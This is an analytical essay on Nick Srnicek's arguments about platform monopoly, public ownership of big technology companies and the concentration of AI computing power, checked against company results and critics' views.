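# Nick Srnicek on public ownership and regulation of big technology platforms

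## Srnicek's account of platform power, 2015 to 2017

Nick Srnicek is a political economist who works on the digital economy and artificial intelligence. His first book, *Inventing the Future* (2015), written with Alex Williams, is about postcapitalism and a world without work. His second, *Platform Capitalism*, is a short economic history of companies such as Google, Facebook, Amazon and Uber. King's College London's profile page *Nick Srnicek* dates it to 2016, while Koh (2017), in *Book Review*, gives 2017. Srnicek joined King's in 2017 and is now Senior Lecturer in Digital Economy there.

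Srnicek argues that the largest platforms tend towards monopoly because of how the business works, and that breaking them up would do more harm than good because their size is part of what makes them useful. Governments should therefore, he argues, at least impose utility regulation, meaning rules on access, price or conduct for an essential service that remains privately owned. His ideal is public ownership, by a state, city, cooperative or international body on behalf of the public. He put the argument in this form in a 2019 interview with Haberkorn, in *Bigger Than the USSR*. *Platform Capitalism* has much less on the remedy. It proposes public platforms in its closing pages, and Koh, who otherwise admired the book, found that part thin compared with the rest.

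### How a platform gains power

In *The challenges of platform capitalism*, an essay for the British think tank IPPR, Srnicek treats the technology companies first of all as businesses under competitive pressure, and asks what that pressure makes them do. Most criticism of the companies around 2016 concerned their politics and values, and he thought it missed this basic point.

The book gives the history behind this, and Carrigan reproduces long passages of it in *Notes on Platform Capitalism*. Manufacturing had been growing less profitable for decades, so investors looked for returns elsewhere. In the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, they put more than $256 billion into some 50,000 technology companies. Annual investment in computers and related equipment rose from $50.1 billion in 1980 to $412.8 billion in 2000, and companies laid millions of miles of fibre-optic and submarine cable. The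 cables remained after the bubble burst. Low interest rates then pushed investors towards riskier bets, including young companies with no profits. Srnicek regards those low rates as a condition of the platforms' rise, which matters for his forecast about Uber.

A platform is a business that connects two or more groups, such as buyers and sellers. The idea is older than the internet, and Srnicek's example is the shopping mall, which brings shops and customers together. A traditional car maker, by contrast, buys parts, assembles them and sells the finished car. Digital technology also lets a platform's owner easily record what the groups do, because their dealings take place on the platform. The owner sets the rules for those dealings too.

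Srnicek sorts platforms into five types by how they make money. Advertising platforms (Google, Facebook) analyse what they know about users and sell advertising space. Cloud platforms (Amazon's AWS) rent out computing hardware and software. Industrial platforms (Siemens, General Electric) connect factory machinery to the internet. Product platforms turn a good into a service that customers rent or subscribe to, as Spotify does with music. "Lean" platforms (Uber, Airbnb) own as little as possible. One corporation can combine several types, as Amazon does.

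Data links these otherwise different businesses. Srnicek uses John Deere, the maker of farm machinery, to show that the model has spread well beyond Silicon Valley. The company's platform connects farmers, seed and chemical producers, tractors and sensors. John Deere collects the resulting data and uses it to predict when and where to plant a crop, and to reduce wear on its machines. The better service gives it an advantage over competitors and attracts more customers, whose activity supplies more data. Platforms often speed up this process with cross-subsidy, giving one product away and earning money elsewhere. Free email accounts cost Google money, for example, but keep people on its services.

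Srnicek next argues that a company competing on data has a reason to enter any field where it can collect more, and to buy any start-up that has found a new way to do so. He uses this to explain Google's move into self-driving cars and household devices, the wave of acquisitions by Google, Facebook and Amazon, and why a search engine, a social network and an online shop came to compete with one another. At the same time, each company tries to keep users inside its own apps and services, which the book calls the enclosure of ecosystems.

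He overstates the case when he writes that such ventures are simply new ways to extract data. Waymo, the self-driving car company that Google's parent Alphabet owns, was providing more than 400,000 rides a week by February 2026, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). A taxi business of that size is worth having for the fares. Data may well explain why platforms expand so readily into neighbouring markets, but ordinary profit also explains much of it, and from 2018 Srnicek himself gave computing power a larger role.

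### Network effects and natural monopoly

Data alone would give a large platform an advantage, but Srnicek's argument that platforms tend toward monopoly relies more on the network effect, meaning that a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. He says people who dislike Facebook still join because their friends and family are already there, and by joining they give the next person the same reason. Uber's network effect is between riders and drivers, who each join only if there are enough of the other.

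A larger network's advantage can be steep, as an example that is not Srnicek's shows. A network of *n* users has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 1,000 people can form 499,500 pairs and 100 people can form 4,950. A rival a tenth the size therefore offers about a hundredth of the possible connections.

That count overstates the larger network's advantage because it values every pair equally, when most people want to reach a few dozen others. A person choosing between the two networks compares 999 possible contacts with 99, only a tenfold difference. A small network would serve someone well if it included all their friends, but a competitor would have difficulty getting them all to move at once.

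Srnicek calls the big platforms natural monopolies. A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply or better than several can. Water supply is the usual example, since a second set of pipes under the same street would cost a great deal and add almost nothing. For social networks the argument is mainly about quality, because one network with everybody on it is more useful than five with a fifth of the people each.

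But a network effect does not always produce a natural monopoly. People with email accounts at different companies can write to one another, so they all benefit from a huge network that no single firm has to own. Users can also keep accounts with two competing services. Srnicek discussed this second possibility for voice assistants in the Haberkorn interview, and thought the extra cost and trouble would keep it from becoming widespread. His conclusion about monopoly is strongest where a company can keep its network closed and using two services is a nuisance. That describes Facebook better than Uber, whose riders can quickly install a second app.

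### Privacy violations as a business result

The same reasoning leads Srnicek, in the IPPR essay, to the unusual view that privacy scandals are "necessary consequences of platform capitalism", though the companies could present them as mistakes. By 2016, Google's Street View cars had collected data from household wi-fi networks as they drove past, and critics had denounced the television maker Vizio for spying on people through their sets. If data is the central resource and competition rewards whichever company has the most, every company has a constant reason to test the limits of what people regard as private. Some will go too far, and if one apologises and stops, the others still have the same reason to test those limits.

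Srnicek told Haberkorn that Facebook could not regulate itself, whatever its employees intended, because it depends on advertising and internet advertising depends on surveillance. Better managers or sincere promises will therefore not solve the problem. Here his theory begins to favour changing who controls platforms over changing how they behave.

The argument explains a pressure, but it cannot show that any particular scandal had to happen. The pressure also does not always lead companies to collect more data. In the same interview, Srnicek suggested that Facebook was giving up some quantity for quality when it announced that it wanted people to spend less but better time on the site. False news and junk were driving people away or making them stop posting, which left the company with worse information about them. The conflict between privacy and revenue remains. In January 2026, Facebook's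 parent company, Meta (2026), told investors that it had agreed with the European Commission on further changes to its "less personalized ads". It warned in the same passage that legal and regulatory pressure in Europe and the United States could significantly hurt its results.

### Two forecasts

Enough time has passed to check two of Srnicek's predictions. He expected ride-hailing and similar services to be short-lived, and he thought advertising was a weak foundation for Google and Facebook. Uber, Alphabet and Meta have since reported the following results.

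| | Revenue, 2025 | Growth on 2024 | Operating income, 2024 | Operating income, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | $52.0bn | 18% | $2.8bn | $5.6bn |
| Alphabet | $402.8bn | 15% | $112.4bn | $129.0bn |
| Meta | $201.0bn | 22% | $69.4bn | $83.3bn |

Srnicek argued that lean platforms such as Uber and Airbnb were losing money even though they left most of their costs to others. Uber's drivers paid for fuel, maintenance and insurance, and Airbnb's hosts paid for cleaning. The companies survived on what he called "venture capital welfare". Uber had been losing $1 billion a year fighting a Chinese competitor before it gave up. Srnicek expected the platforms' costs to rise because cities were beginning to regulate them and workers were organising for better pay. He wrote that most of the firms would go bankrupt, become luxury services for the rich or turn into a different kind of business.

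Srnicek was wrong about Uber. It doubled its operating income in 2025 and generated $9.8 billion in free cash flow, the cash left after investment in equipment. (Its net income of $10.1 billion is a less useful figure because it includes a $5.0 billion tax benefit.) The growth continued in the third quarter of 2026, when customers' total spending on the platform rose 20% to $59.8 billion and operating income reached $1.4 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). Srnicek did have a point about the scale of the subsidy. Investors waited a very long time for profits, and at the end of 2025 Uber still had an accumulated deficit (roughly, all its past losses minus all its past profits) of $10.6 billion.

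Uber has not become a luxury service either. Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026) reports 202 million monthly users and growth of roughly 40% over the year in trips on both its motorcycle service and its premium cars. Srnicek's third possibility, a change of business model, comes closer to what happened. Customers now spend nearly as much on deliveries as on rides, and advertising brings in more than $2 billion a year. But he had expected Uber to own a fleet of self-driving cars, whereas it relies mostly on partners to supply them and remains an intermediary that takes a share of each transaction. Uber's accounts alone cannot show what happened to "most" such firms, since the ones that failed no longer publish any, but Uber was his main example.

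Srnicek's mistake is surprising because his own theory gave him a reason to expect the opposite. A service with enough drivers to attract riders, and enough riders to attract drivers, has an advantage that a newcomer must spend heavily to match. Srnicek gave more weight to regulation and wages. This advantage does not necessarily mean that Uber is heading for monopoly, since its defeat in China shows that a well-funded rival can beat it in a single market. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says in the Uber remarks that transport is too important to be "winner-take-all", though a dominant company would say so in any case.

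In the Haberkorn interview, Srnicek gave three reasons for doubt about advertising. Businesses cut their advertising first in a recession. Online advertising was growing more slowly each year because less newspaper and television advertising money remained to capture. Google and Facebook together already had half or more of the Western online advertising market, so each could soon grow only at the other's expense. He thought Amazon was better placed because it had a cloud computing business and online shopping was still just under a tenth of American retail.

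The last two reasons have not held up. Alphabet earned $294.7 billion from advertising in 2025, about 73% of its revenue, and Meta earned $196.2 billion, about 98%. Their combined advertising revenue rose by almost $66 billion in one year, so neither was merely taking business from the other. Meta showed 12% more advertisements than in 2024 and charged 9% more for each. This error does little to weaken the case for public control and may even strengthen it, because if advertising had been as fragile as Srnicek supposed, the two companies might have lost power without government action.

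His point about recessions is harder to judge, because a year of strong growth does not test it. Alphabet does list reduced spending by advertisers among the threats to its business in *Item 1A. Risk Factors* of its annual report.

Alphabet has also moved towards the kind of business that he thought sounder. Its cloud division made $13.9 billion in operating income in 2025, compared with $139.4 billion from Google Services, which includes search and YouTube, according to Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*. But cloud revenue then doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 24% of the company's total, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Search revenue grew 12% over the same period.

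Meta has made no comparable move. Srnicek had warned that a company that relies on advertising to pay for everything else is bound by the limits of advertising. In 2025 Meta's apps earned $102.5 billion in operating income. Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, lost $19.2 billion, leaving the company with an operating profit of $83.3 billion.

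## The proposal for public ownership and its difficulties, 2017 to 2019

Srnicek ended *Platform Capitalism* with the idea of public platforms, and he applied it to particular companies in two articles for the British newspaper the Guardian. *We need to nationalise Google, Facebook and Amazon* appeared on 30 August 2017. The second article followed in April 2019. According to its headline, the only way to rein in big tech is to treat it "as a public service". He explained the proposal at more length in two interviews, one with the historian Lise Butler, published as *Technology, capitalism, and the future of the left* (2018), and one with Haberkorn. The account below relies on his book, the interviews and published summaries of the articles, not on the articles themselves.

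Srnicek argued in 2017 that the three companies had little competition and had grown too big to operate in their users' interests, according to Engage Web's *Should major search engines and social media sites be nationalised?*. His examples included Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and Amazon's move into groceries, which he thought could start a price war. In the 2019 article, he argued that more competition could make the companies' influence worse, and he recommended unions and public ownership instead.

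### From natural monopoly to public ownership

Srnicek told Haberkorn that the justification was largely the same as it had been for water and electricity. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The largest platforms are natural monopolies.
2. They provide a public good.
3. Natural monopolies that provide a public good belong under democratic control.
4. The largest platforms therefore belong under democratic control.

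Economists usually reserve the term "public good" for things like street lighting, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and which is hard to withhold from people who do not pay. Facebook can close anyone's account, so it does not qualify in that sense. Srnicek seems to mean a service that most people depend on. He told Butler that the platforms were becoming common infrastructure and that the public therefore examined their conduct more closely.

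Srnicek accepts utility regulation as a minimum form of control over the platforms, but he prefers public ownership because of their business model. In his account, a regulator can limit prices or guarantee access, but a company that sells advertising still profits from collecting more data. A public owner could give the company a different aim.

In *A Common Platform*, a report for the think tanks Common Wealth and the Democracy Collaborative, Hanna, Lawrence and Peters (2020) use evidence from American energy companies to argue that strict regulation of privately owned utilities has done little to curb excessive costs, political influence or environmental damage. They also cite the free-market economist Milton Friedman, who accepted that either public regulation or public ownership might be a lesser evil than an unregulated monopoly in an essential service. Friedman's remark supports government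 intervention in such monopolies, but it gives no reason to prefer ownership to regulation.

Srnicek told Butler that he and Williams had never discussed ownership while writing *Inventing the Future*, and that he now thought it crucial. He looked back to 1970s proposals such as Sweden's Meidner plan, which was meant to give workers ownership and democratic control of large parts of the economy. In his view, employers fought these plans so hard because the plans could have led beyond capitalism.

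### Break-ups and the case for competition

In the interview with Haberkorn, Srnicek argued against break-ups using the example of Gmail, which can add information from a message to the user's calendar. This convenience also strengthens the monopoly, so he wants to keep the large service and change who controls it. His account of privacy violations suggests another reason to distrust competition. If companies collect data because they are competing for it, more competitors may collect more data.

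This reasoning works best against splitting up a single network and is much weaker against separating Facebook from Instagram and WhatsApp, which had their own users before Facebook bought them.

Hanna and colleagues raise a different objection, that the pieces of a broken-up company tend to recombine. Their examples are Standard Oil and the telephone company AT&T, both of which American authorities broke up in the twentieth century. But Standard Oil's successors took several decades to recombine, and keeping a market competitive for that long would be a considerable achievement for any policy.

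The legal case for competition starts with the claim that the platforms are not natural monopolies. In *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021), Hovenkamp argues that they look less like "winner-take-all" businesses the more closely one examines them, and that competition can work in most of their markets. Ducci (2020) takes the idea of natural monopoly more seriously, but examines search, online marketplaces and ride-hailing separately because the possible sources of natural monopoly often differ between them. Both approaches count against applying a single remedy to Google, Facebook and Amazon.

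Other lawyers blame weak enforcement. *Antitrust's High-Tech Exceptionalism* (2021) argues that American courts gave the technology companies special treatment even under traditional doctrine. In *Dominant Digital Platforms*, Salop (2021) calls for stronger action against mergers and against conduct that shuts out rivals. On this view, Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which Srnicek cited in 2017 as a sign of monopoly power, may show only that the authorities should have stopped them.

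Hovenkamp agrees with Srnicek that breaking up firms with strong network effects is costly. One alternative he suggests is compulsory interoperability, which would require services from different providers to work together. This is a more serious challenge to Srnicek than break-ups are, because it would preserve the benefit of one big network without a single owner, as email does.

In *The British Digital Cooperative*, Hind answers that people in such a system would still be consumers choosing between companies, and that free services funded by advertising would still tend to beat paid ones. He may be right, but his objection is to advertising and private power. It would apply equally to twenty competing companies, so it is a different argument from the one based on natural monopoly.

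The monopolies may also not last. Engage Web asked what would have happened if a government had nationalised Myspace at its peak, and suggested that something might replace Facebook within 10 or 15 years. The economist Karl Whelan similarly noted in LSE Business Review (2020) that large technology companies had risen and fallen before. Nine years after Srnicek's first article, Facebook's parent company is larger than ever, which weakens this objection, but a government that bought a platform would still risk seeing it decline.

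### What "public" could mean

Srnicek's proposal is broader than the nationalisation demanded in the headline of the 2017 article. He told Butler that the right scale of ownership was open to debate, and that no general theory would cover every company. Owning Facebook would be different from owning Google or Uber.

Srnicek found it relatively easy to imagine a public Uber, run as a non-profit service like Transport for London, the authority that runs the capital's buses and Underground. A ride begins and ends in one area, where the local authority often already licenses taxis. He also thought people could imagine a public social network fairly easily. A search engine was harder, and a global company built around AI harder still, because each depends more on operating worldwide.

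Srnicek's two lines of argument conflict here. Uber is the easiest of these companies to replace with a public service, but it is also the least plausible natural monopoly, since riders can install a second app. Search and social networking fit the monopoly argument better but are much harder for any existing public body to own. A city could still have good reasons to run a ride-hailing service, such as better pay for drivers, but those reasons do not depend on Srnicek's theory of monopoly.

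### State surveillance

A public Facebook could give a government an intimate record of its citizens. *Platform Capitalism* says in a parenthesis that public platforms must be independent of the surveillance state, and Butler asked Srnicek how that could work. He called a merger of the two a nightmare scenario and pointed to China's plans for social credit, under which he feared that data from social media would feed into a government score for each citizen. (A year later he told Haberkorn that fears about the Chinese system were overblown.)

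Srnicek proposed legal and technical protection to keep the government from reading the data. The legal protection would be modelled on the postal service. Many states own theirs, but the law prevents officials from simply opening letters. Encryption would make the data very difficult for the government to read even if it tried.

This is a good answer for private messages. The operator of a messaging service can carry an encrypted message without reading it, much as a postal worker can deliver a sealed letter. But a search engine normally has to process a query to answer it, and a social network that recommends posts needs some data about what people like. The operators of those services would hold readable data, and users would depend mainly on the law to protect their privacy.

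Hanna and colleagues go further and would stop much of the data collection. They want any law that takes a platform into public ownership to include privacy rules, and they compare this to nationalising fossil fuel companies to wind them down. Collecting less data would protect people better than a promise not to look at it, but it would also remove much of the platform's income. Srnicek did not explain in either interview how a public Facebook would pay for itself without targeted advertising.

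Private ownership does not keep data from the state either. Hind writes that American and British intelligence agencies already have access to data from Facebook and Google. Public and private ownership therefore both need strong legal limits, although a public owner would have fewer commercial reasons to collect so much data.

### Many industries and many countries

Earlier governments nationalised companies in single markets such as oil, railways and water. Srnicek told Haberkorn that Amazon alone covers online shopping, manufacturing, logistics, cloud computing, groceries and computer hardware. A state that bought all of it would be selling groceries and making gadgets as well as owning essential infrastructure.

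The obvious solution is to take only the essential parts into public ownership. Hanna and colleagues' plan for Britain, which relies on regulation, would cover Google's search engine but leave out its payment service, its Chromecast devices and the AI laboratory DeepMind. Applying the same division to ownership would separate the search engine from the rest of the company, which is a form of break-up, so Srnicek would have to accept some loss of the convenience he wants to preserve.

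Public ownership is also difficult because the platforms operate across borders. Data about Europeans may be stored on servers in the United States and be subject to the laws of both places. Srnicek wondered whether nationalisation could make sense at all for a country where Google provides services but has no premises. He thought a transnational body would be the ideal owner, but he saw no institution willing to take on the role and no social movement pushing for it.

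Competition authorities face some of the same difficulty. The Oxford economist Peter Neary, who called the technology giants a classic natural monopoly in LSE Business Review, said that action against them would also have to be almost global. But regulation has one practical advantage over ownership, because a country can set conditions for doing business with its residents without buying anything. A medium-sized country could realistically require Google to hold a licence, but it has no comparable way to acquire the company.

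Srnicek said that it was "not entirely clear" what nationalising Google and Facebook would mean technically, economically or politically. He described proposals for a transnational owner as mostly "free-floating ideas", though he valued them for widening people's sense of what was possible. In the meantime, he expected states to take over digital infrastructure for reasons of national security more than democracy. His example was a nationally owned 5G mobile network that would keep China out, which the first Trump administration had reportedly considered.

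### Private rivals and Ride Austin

A public body could avoid these problems by starting its own platform, but it would have to compete with the existing ones. Srnicek's example was Ride Austin, a non-profit ride-hailing service in Texas. He told Haberkorn that it had done well while the city banned Uber and Lyft, then lost about 70% of its rides when they returned.

According to MIT Technology Review's *Hailing a Different Ride in Austin* (2017), Uber and Lyft left the city voluntarily in May 2016 after spending $8.2 million on a local election campaign and losing, so "banned" is not quite right. The dispute was over city rules that required fingerprint checks for drivers. Ride Austin started that year and followed the rules. Texas then passed a law that overrode the rules, and the two companies returned on 29 May 2017, as Community Impact (2017) reported.

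Ride Austin provided 59,000 rides in the week before Uber and Lyft returned and 22,000 two weeks later, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2018). Ridership eventually settled at 10,000 to 15,000 a week, 75% to 83% below its level before their return. The Texas Tribune's *Ride-hailing nonprofit struggles to survive in Austin* (2017) noted that students leaving for the summer explained part of the early drop, but their absence does not explain why ridership never recovered. Ride Austin cut its fares to match its rivals' without cutting drivers' pay, and later halved its full-time staff. Three other local services closed.

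Srnicek concluded that governments may sometimes have to ban the big platforms for alternatives to survive. Uber could use investors' money to undercut competitors, one of which had accused it of booking and cancelling rides to clog up the service. He pointed to Ethiopia, where a ban on foreign ride-hailing companies had made room for local ones that could cope with slow internet and few smartphones. China had blocked American platforms and built rivals that he considered more sophisticated in many cases, but their close ties to state surveillance made China a poor model for Europe.

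The Austin case supports him only in part. Ride Austin lost $6.3 million between May and December 2016, while Uber and Lyft were away. Some of that was surely the cost of starting up, but their absence was not enough to make the service profitable. Ride Austin was also a charity-minded non-profit without a city budget behind it, so it is an imperfect test of what a public authority could do. It operated for three years after Uber and Lyft returned, then closed in June 2020, during the pandemic. It had by then provided 3 million rides and paid drivers $38 million, according to Community Impact's *RideAustin shuts down operations* (2020).

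Srnicek said less about the state government's role. Austin had made its own rules and its voters had backed them, but the state cancelled them within about a year. A city that wanted to protect its own version of Uber would need the state to consent, or at least not to intervene.

### Two fuller plans

Hind, who thanks Srnicek for help with his paper, and Hanna and colleagues both try to answer questions the interviews leave open. Hanna and colleagues recommend public ownership for the United States, where most of the companies are based, and regulation for Britain. Hind proposes that Britain build a new public institution.

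| | Who would own | Who would govern | How the public would acquire the assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues, US | An independent public trust with a majority or controlling stake | Several groups, with the government as one of them | Share purchases, gradual share transfers, or break-up followed by conversion |
| Hanna and colleagues, UK | Private shareholders, as now | Company managers, under licence from a new regulator | No transfer |
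| Hind | UK citizens and residents, as members of a cooperative | Staff and assemblies of people chosen by lot | New services, built with a public grant |

The American trust would vote the public's shares, and its independence is supposed to protect the platforms from policy changes whenever a different party wins in Washington. The gradual transfer of shares is a version of the Meidner plan that Srnicek admired. In Britain, the regulator would set dominant platforms' prices, limit their profit margins and restrict some kinds of data collection.

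Buying the companies would be very expensive. Hind gives the combined market value of Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Facebook in the second quarter of 2019 as $4.7 trillion, so 51% of the five would have cost about $2.4 trillion. The government would also be paying for advertising businesses it meant to partly dismantle. Compulsory transfers would shift some of the cost to existing shareholders, who would presumably fight the transfers in court and in Congress.

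An American trust would also govern services for the rest of the world. Hanna and colleagues note that Facebook had more than twice as many users in Asia as in North America, and they say people everywhere should share in ownership and governance. They suggest nested layers of decision-making but do not specify the design, so Srnicek's jurisdiction problem remains unsolved.

Hind is much more specific about who would decide. Thirty residents of one area, chosen by lot and paid for a day's work a week, would oversee the British Digital Cooperative for a year at a time. Every four years a national assembly of 100 people, also chosen by lot, would spend six months rewriting the cooperative's instructions. The assembly would also appoint the next chief executive, with the prime minister appointing only the first. The cooperative would adapt free software to build social media, messaging and other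 services. A grant from a public investment fund would pay to set it up.

This avoids the purchase price and most of the legal conflict with foreign owners. But Hind would leave people free to use commercial platforms, and he accepts that the public network must rival them in size. He hopes that material from the BBC, museums and libraries will attract users. It might attract visitors, but a social network also depends on their friends moving too, and Hind has no convincing way to make that happen. Ride Austin's customers could at least enjoy the service without persuading anyone else to switch.

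James Muldoon's *Platform Socialism* (2022) instead proposes local platforms for rides, short-term rentals and food delivery, and national ones for services such as healthcare, according to Mahnič's (2022) review for the London School of Economics. Muldoon thinks search engines and social networks are difficult to decentralise without destroying what makes them useful, which is close to what Srnicek told Butler. Mahnič asks whether people should in fact give up some of that convenience. Srnicek's case against break-ups depends on preserving it, so agreeing with Mahnič would weaken his argument.

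## From shared data to computing power, 2018 to 2020

A public Uber or Facebook would replace a service people already use, but by 2018 Srnicek was also thinking about what the companies would sell next. In his interview with Butler, he said that Google had begun calling itself an "AI-first company" and that Amazon, Facebook and Alibaba were heading the same way. He expected a few firms to own AI and rent it to every other business, and he thought Amazon and Google were the most likely suppliers in the West.

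His explanation at the time was data. In machine learning, the method behind current AI, a program learns a task from a large number of examples. Srnicek thought only the platforms could do this well, because they had spent years collecting examples. He therefore looked to data ownership for a remedy.

### Who would own a tumour detector

Srnicek gave the example of a company that trains a program on health data, such as scans, to estimate whether a tumour is cancerous. Normally the company would control the data, the machines and the finished product, which it could then sell back to hospitals. Srnicek suggested treating Google instead as an "algorithmic factory" that processes a raw material belonging to someone else.

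Patients and hospitals would supply the scans, and the public would own them. A public body would pay Google to train the detector, which the public would then own. Srnicek did not discuss licences, but an owner normally decides who may use its property and on what terms. The public body could let public hospitals use the detector for free, charge private clinics for it and refuse it to an insurance company. Google would need a licence to use it too.

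This is much easier than nationalising Google, because a single health service could do it without buying a company or waiting for a transnational owner to appear.

Srnicek said that public ownership of data "should change" the ownership of anything derived from it, but owning the data does not by itself make a public body the owner of what a company builds with it. Before handing over any scans, the public body would have to insist on a contract that pays the company a fee for its work and leaves the public body owning the result.

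Ownership is harder to settle when the training data comes from several sources. Developers often start with a model already trained on other images and then train it further on scans. If public scans made up a twentieth of the examples, the public's claim to the whole detector would be debatable, and two countries that pooled their scans would both have a claim. A few hospitals could agree on shares in advance, but millions of people whose writing went into a chatbot could not.

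Individual consent is a separate problem, because the public would own scans of individual patients' bodies. A patient might be glad to have a scan used for cancer research but object to it being licensed to an insurer. Srnicek did not say whether patients could refuse, or what would happen if they changed their minds. Deleting a scan from the archive does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

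The contractor would also keep its machines and whatever its engineers had learned. If only one or two companies could do the work, they could demand a high fee or a share of the product. Srnicek told Butler that thinking about such solutions was "only at the beginning stages".

### Three causes of monopoly in AI

Two years later he had changed his emphasis. In *Data, Compute, Labour*, Srnicek (2020) argued that the monopolisation of AI was "not just – or even primarily – a data issue". He wrote the essay, dated 30 June 2020, for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. Most economic writing about AI concerned automation and jobs. Srnicek thought that it neglected how AI could concentrate capital in a few companies, and that the few scholars who did study this looked mainly at data. He argued that fixed capital and skilled staff also mattered.

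Fixed capital means long-lived equipment and buildings that a company must pay for before it can sell anything. For AI the important part is compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models. More compute tends to make a model more accurate. It also speeds up the experiments developers run to find out what works. If one company can train a model in a day and its competitor needs a week, the first can try seven versions while the second tries one. Models also become less accurate as the world changes, and the faster company can update its models sooner.

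Its researchers can also test ideas that nobody else can afford to. Srnicek quotes an investor who compared a really big computer to "a time warp", because it lets people do now what may not become economical for a decade.

Few people knew how to use such hardware efficiently, and those who did earned very high salaries. DeepMind spent nearly £400 million on staff and related costs in 2018. University researchers moved to companies for access to the hardware as well as for the pay.

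These causes strengthen each other. Compute attracts skilled staff, who get more out of it and build a better service. That service brings in more users and more data. A newcomer with plenty of data would still lack the machines, and even if it bought them, it would struggle to hire people to run them.

This mechanism differs from Facebook's network effect, since a tumour detector is useful to someone whether or not their friends use it. It is closer to the natural monopoly of a water company. But high fixed costs do not always lead to one supplier. Srnicek's evidence on spending covers three large companies that compete with one another, so it better supports a prediction of a few dominant firms than one of strict monopoly.

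The emphasis on infrastructure probably predates the essay. Verdegem (2022), in *Dismantling AI capitalism*, cites a lecture Srnicek gave in Jena in 2019 for the idea that the AI giants were becoming global rentiers, owners who collect income from something others need. Smaller companies would depend on the giants' hardware, and the giants would control what happened on it.

### The growth of capital spending

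The essay's figures are now mainly of historical interest. Srnicek wrote that the compute needed to train the largest models had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. That is about 18 doublings, which would take just over five years, so the growth runs only to about the end of 2017. His reference list includes an OpenAI analysis from May 2018. He also gave an estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go.

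His other main figure was the $73.5 billion that Amazon, Microsoft and Google spent on capital investment in 2019. It comes from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2020), part of an annual series by the blogger Charles Fitzgerald. The 2025 column below is from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Fitzgerald collected the forecasts at the end of October (*Follow the CAPEX*, 2026).

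| | 2019 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $32bn | $134.7bn | $220bn |
| Google | $23.5bn | $91.5bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $18bn | $118.0bn | $170bn |
| Total | $73.5bn | $344.2bn | $585–595bn |

The three companies spent about 4.7 times as much in 2025 as in 2019, and the forecasts for 2026 are about eight times the 2019 total. Amazon's increase for 2026 may be slightly larger than it looks here. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, compares the $220 billion for 2026 with $128 billion for 2025, while the Platformonomics figure for 2025 also includes equipment Amazon acquired through finance leases.

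These totals cover all capital spending. Amazon's 2019 total included warehouses, cargo jets and grocery stores, and cloud infrastructure was almost certainly less than half of it, according to Platformonomics. Only about 60% of Google's went on technical infrastructure, mostly for search, advertising and YouTube. The $73.5 billion was therefore a poor measure of spending on AI, though Srnicek acknowledged that the companies published no detailed figures for data centres.

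The later figures support Srnicek better. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $96.5 billion of the company's capital spending in 2025, or 72%. That is more than the total capital spending of all three companies combined in 2019. Microsoft, which he had not named among the likely suppliers in 2018, spent the most on infrastructure in both 2024 and 2025, according to Platformonomics. Money alone is also not enough to add capacity quickly. Google already had data centres around the world, but it needed more than a year after the launch of ChatGPT to speed up its building substantially.

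But the advantage is expensive to keep. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon and Google both spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter of 2026. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in that quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. A company that leads today must soon replace much of its equipment, and a public body that built its own data centres would have the same expense.

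A newcomer can also rent computing power instead of building its own, but Srnicek recently argued in The Blockchain Socialist's *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek* that the newer AI firms still depend on the older companies' infrastructure.

### The case that extra data adds little

Some economists and investors doubt that data leads to monopoly. Srnicek cites Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, along with the economists Jason Furman and Robert Seamans and the investors Martin Casado and Peter Lauten. In his summary of their view, more data does not necessarily mean more economic value, because the difference between 94% and 95% accuracy in a model seldom matters.

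Whether the difference matters depends on how serious a mistake is. Over 10,000 cases, the first model makes 600 errors and the second makes 500. Few people would notice the difference in film recommendations, but a hospital would pay a good deal for a tumour detector that made 100 fewer mistakes.

If the sceptics are right, Srnicek's case becomes stronger in one way, since something other than data must explain why so few companies dominate AI. But their objection also applies to his argument that compute makes models more accurate, because an extra percentage point of accuracy is worth no more when it comes from chips than when it comes from data. He would then have to rely on compute's other advantages, speed and the chance to do research that nobody else can do.

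Srnicek accepts that such research may eventually benefit smaller firms as methods become cheaper, but he does not estimate how long that would take. Competitors could tolerate a delay of six months, but ten years would leave them permanently behind.

### Open data and open-source software

In 2020 many policymakers wanted large companies to share their data. The European Commission had suggested making access compulsory in some circumstances, and politicians in Germany had similar plans. Srnicek called opening up data "an ineffective idea at best and a counter-productive idea at worst". He argued that the largest companies would receive even more free data, while everyone else would train models on Amazon's servers.

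Suppose that hospitals published their scans. Google and a start-up could both download them, but Google would train its detector on its own machines, while the start-up would have to rent some, perhaps from Google. The start-up would be better off than before, but so would Google, its competitor.

"Ineffective at best" still goes too far. A tumour detector is far smaller than the largest AI models, and many universities could probably train one if they had the scans. Sharing data can help a lot when people lack data. Srnicek's warning is more convincing for the largest general-purpose models, where compute is the greater obstacle.

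The essay also does not rule out his 2018 proposal. Open data is available to everyone, including Google, whereas a public owner could keep the scans closed and choose its contractor. But the essay shows that owning the scans is not enough, because Google would still own the "factory" and the public would need someone's computers to run and retrain the detector.

Srnicek was just as sceptical about open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. His example was TensorFlow, Google's free set of tools for building AI models. Students who learn it become familiar with how Google works, so the company gains potential employees it did not have to train. Critics had already complained that large companies built private products on free software. Srnicek added that open-source projects bring paid and unpaid workers under a company's influence.

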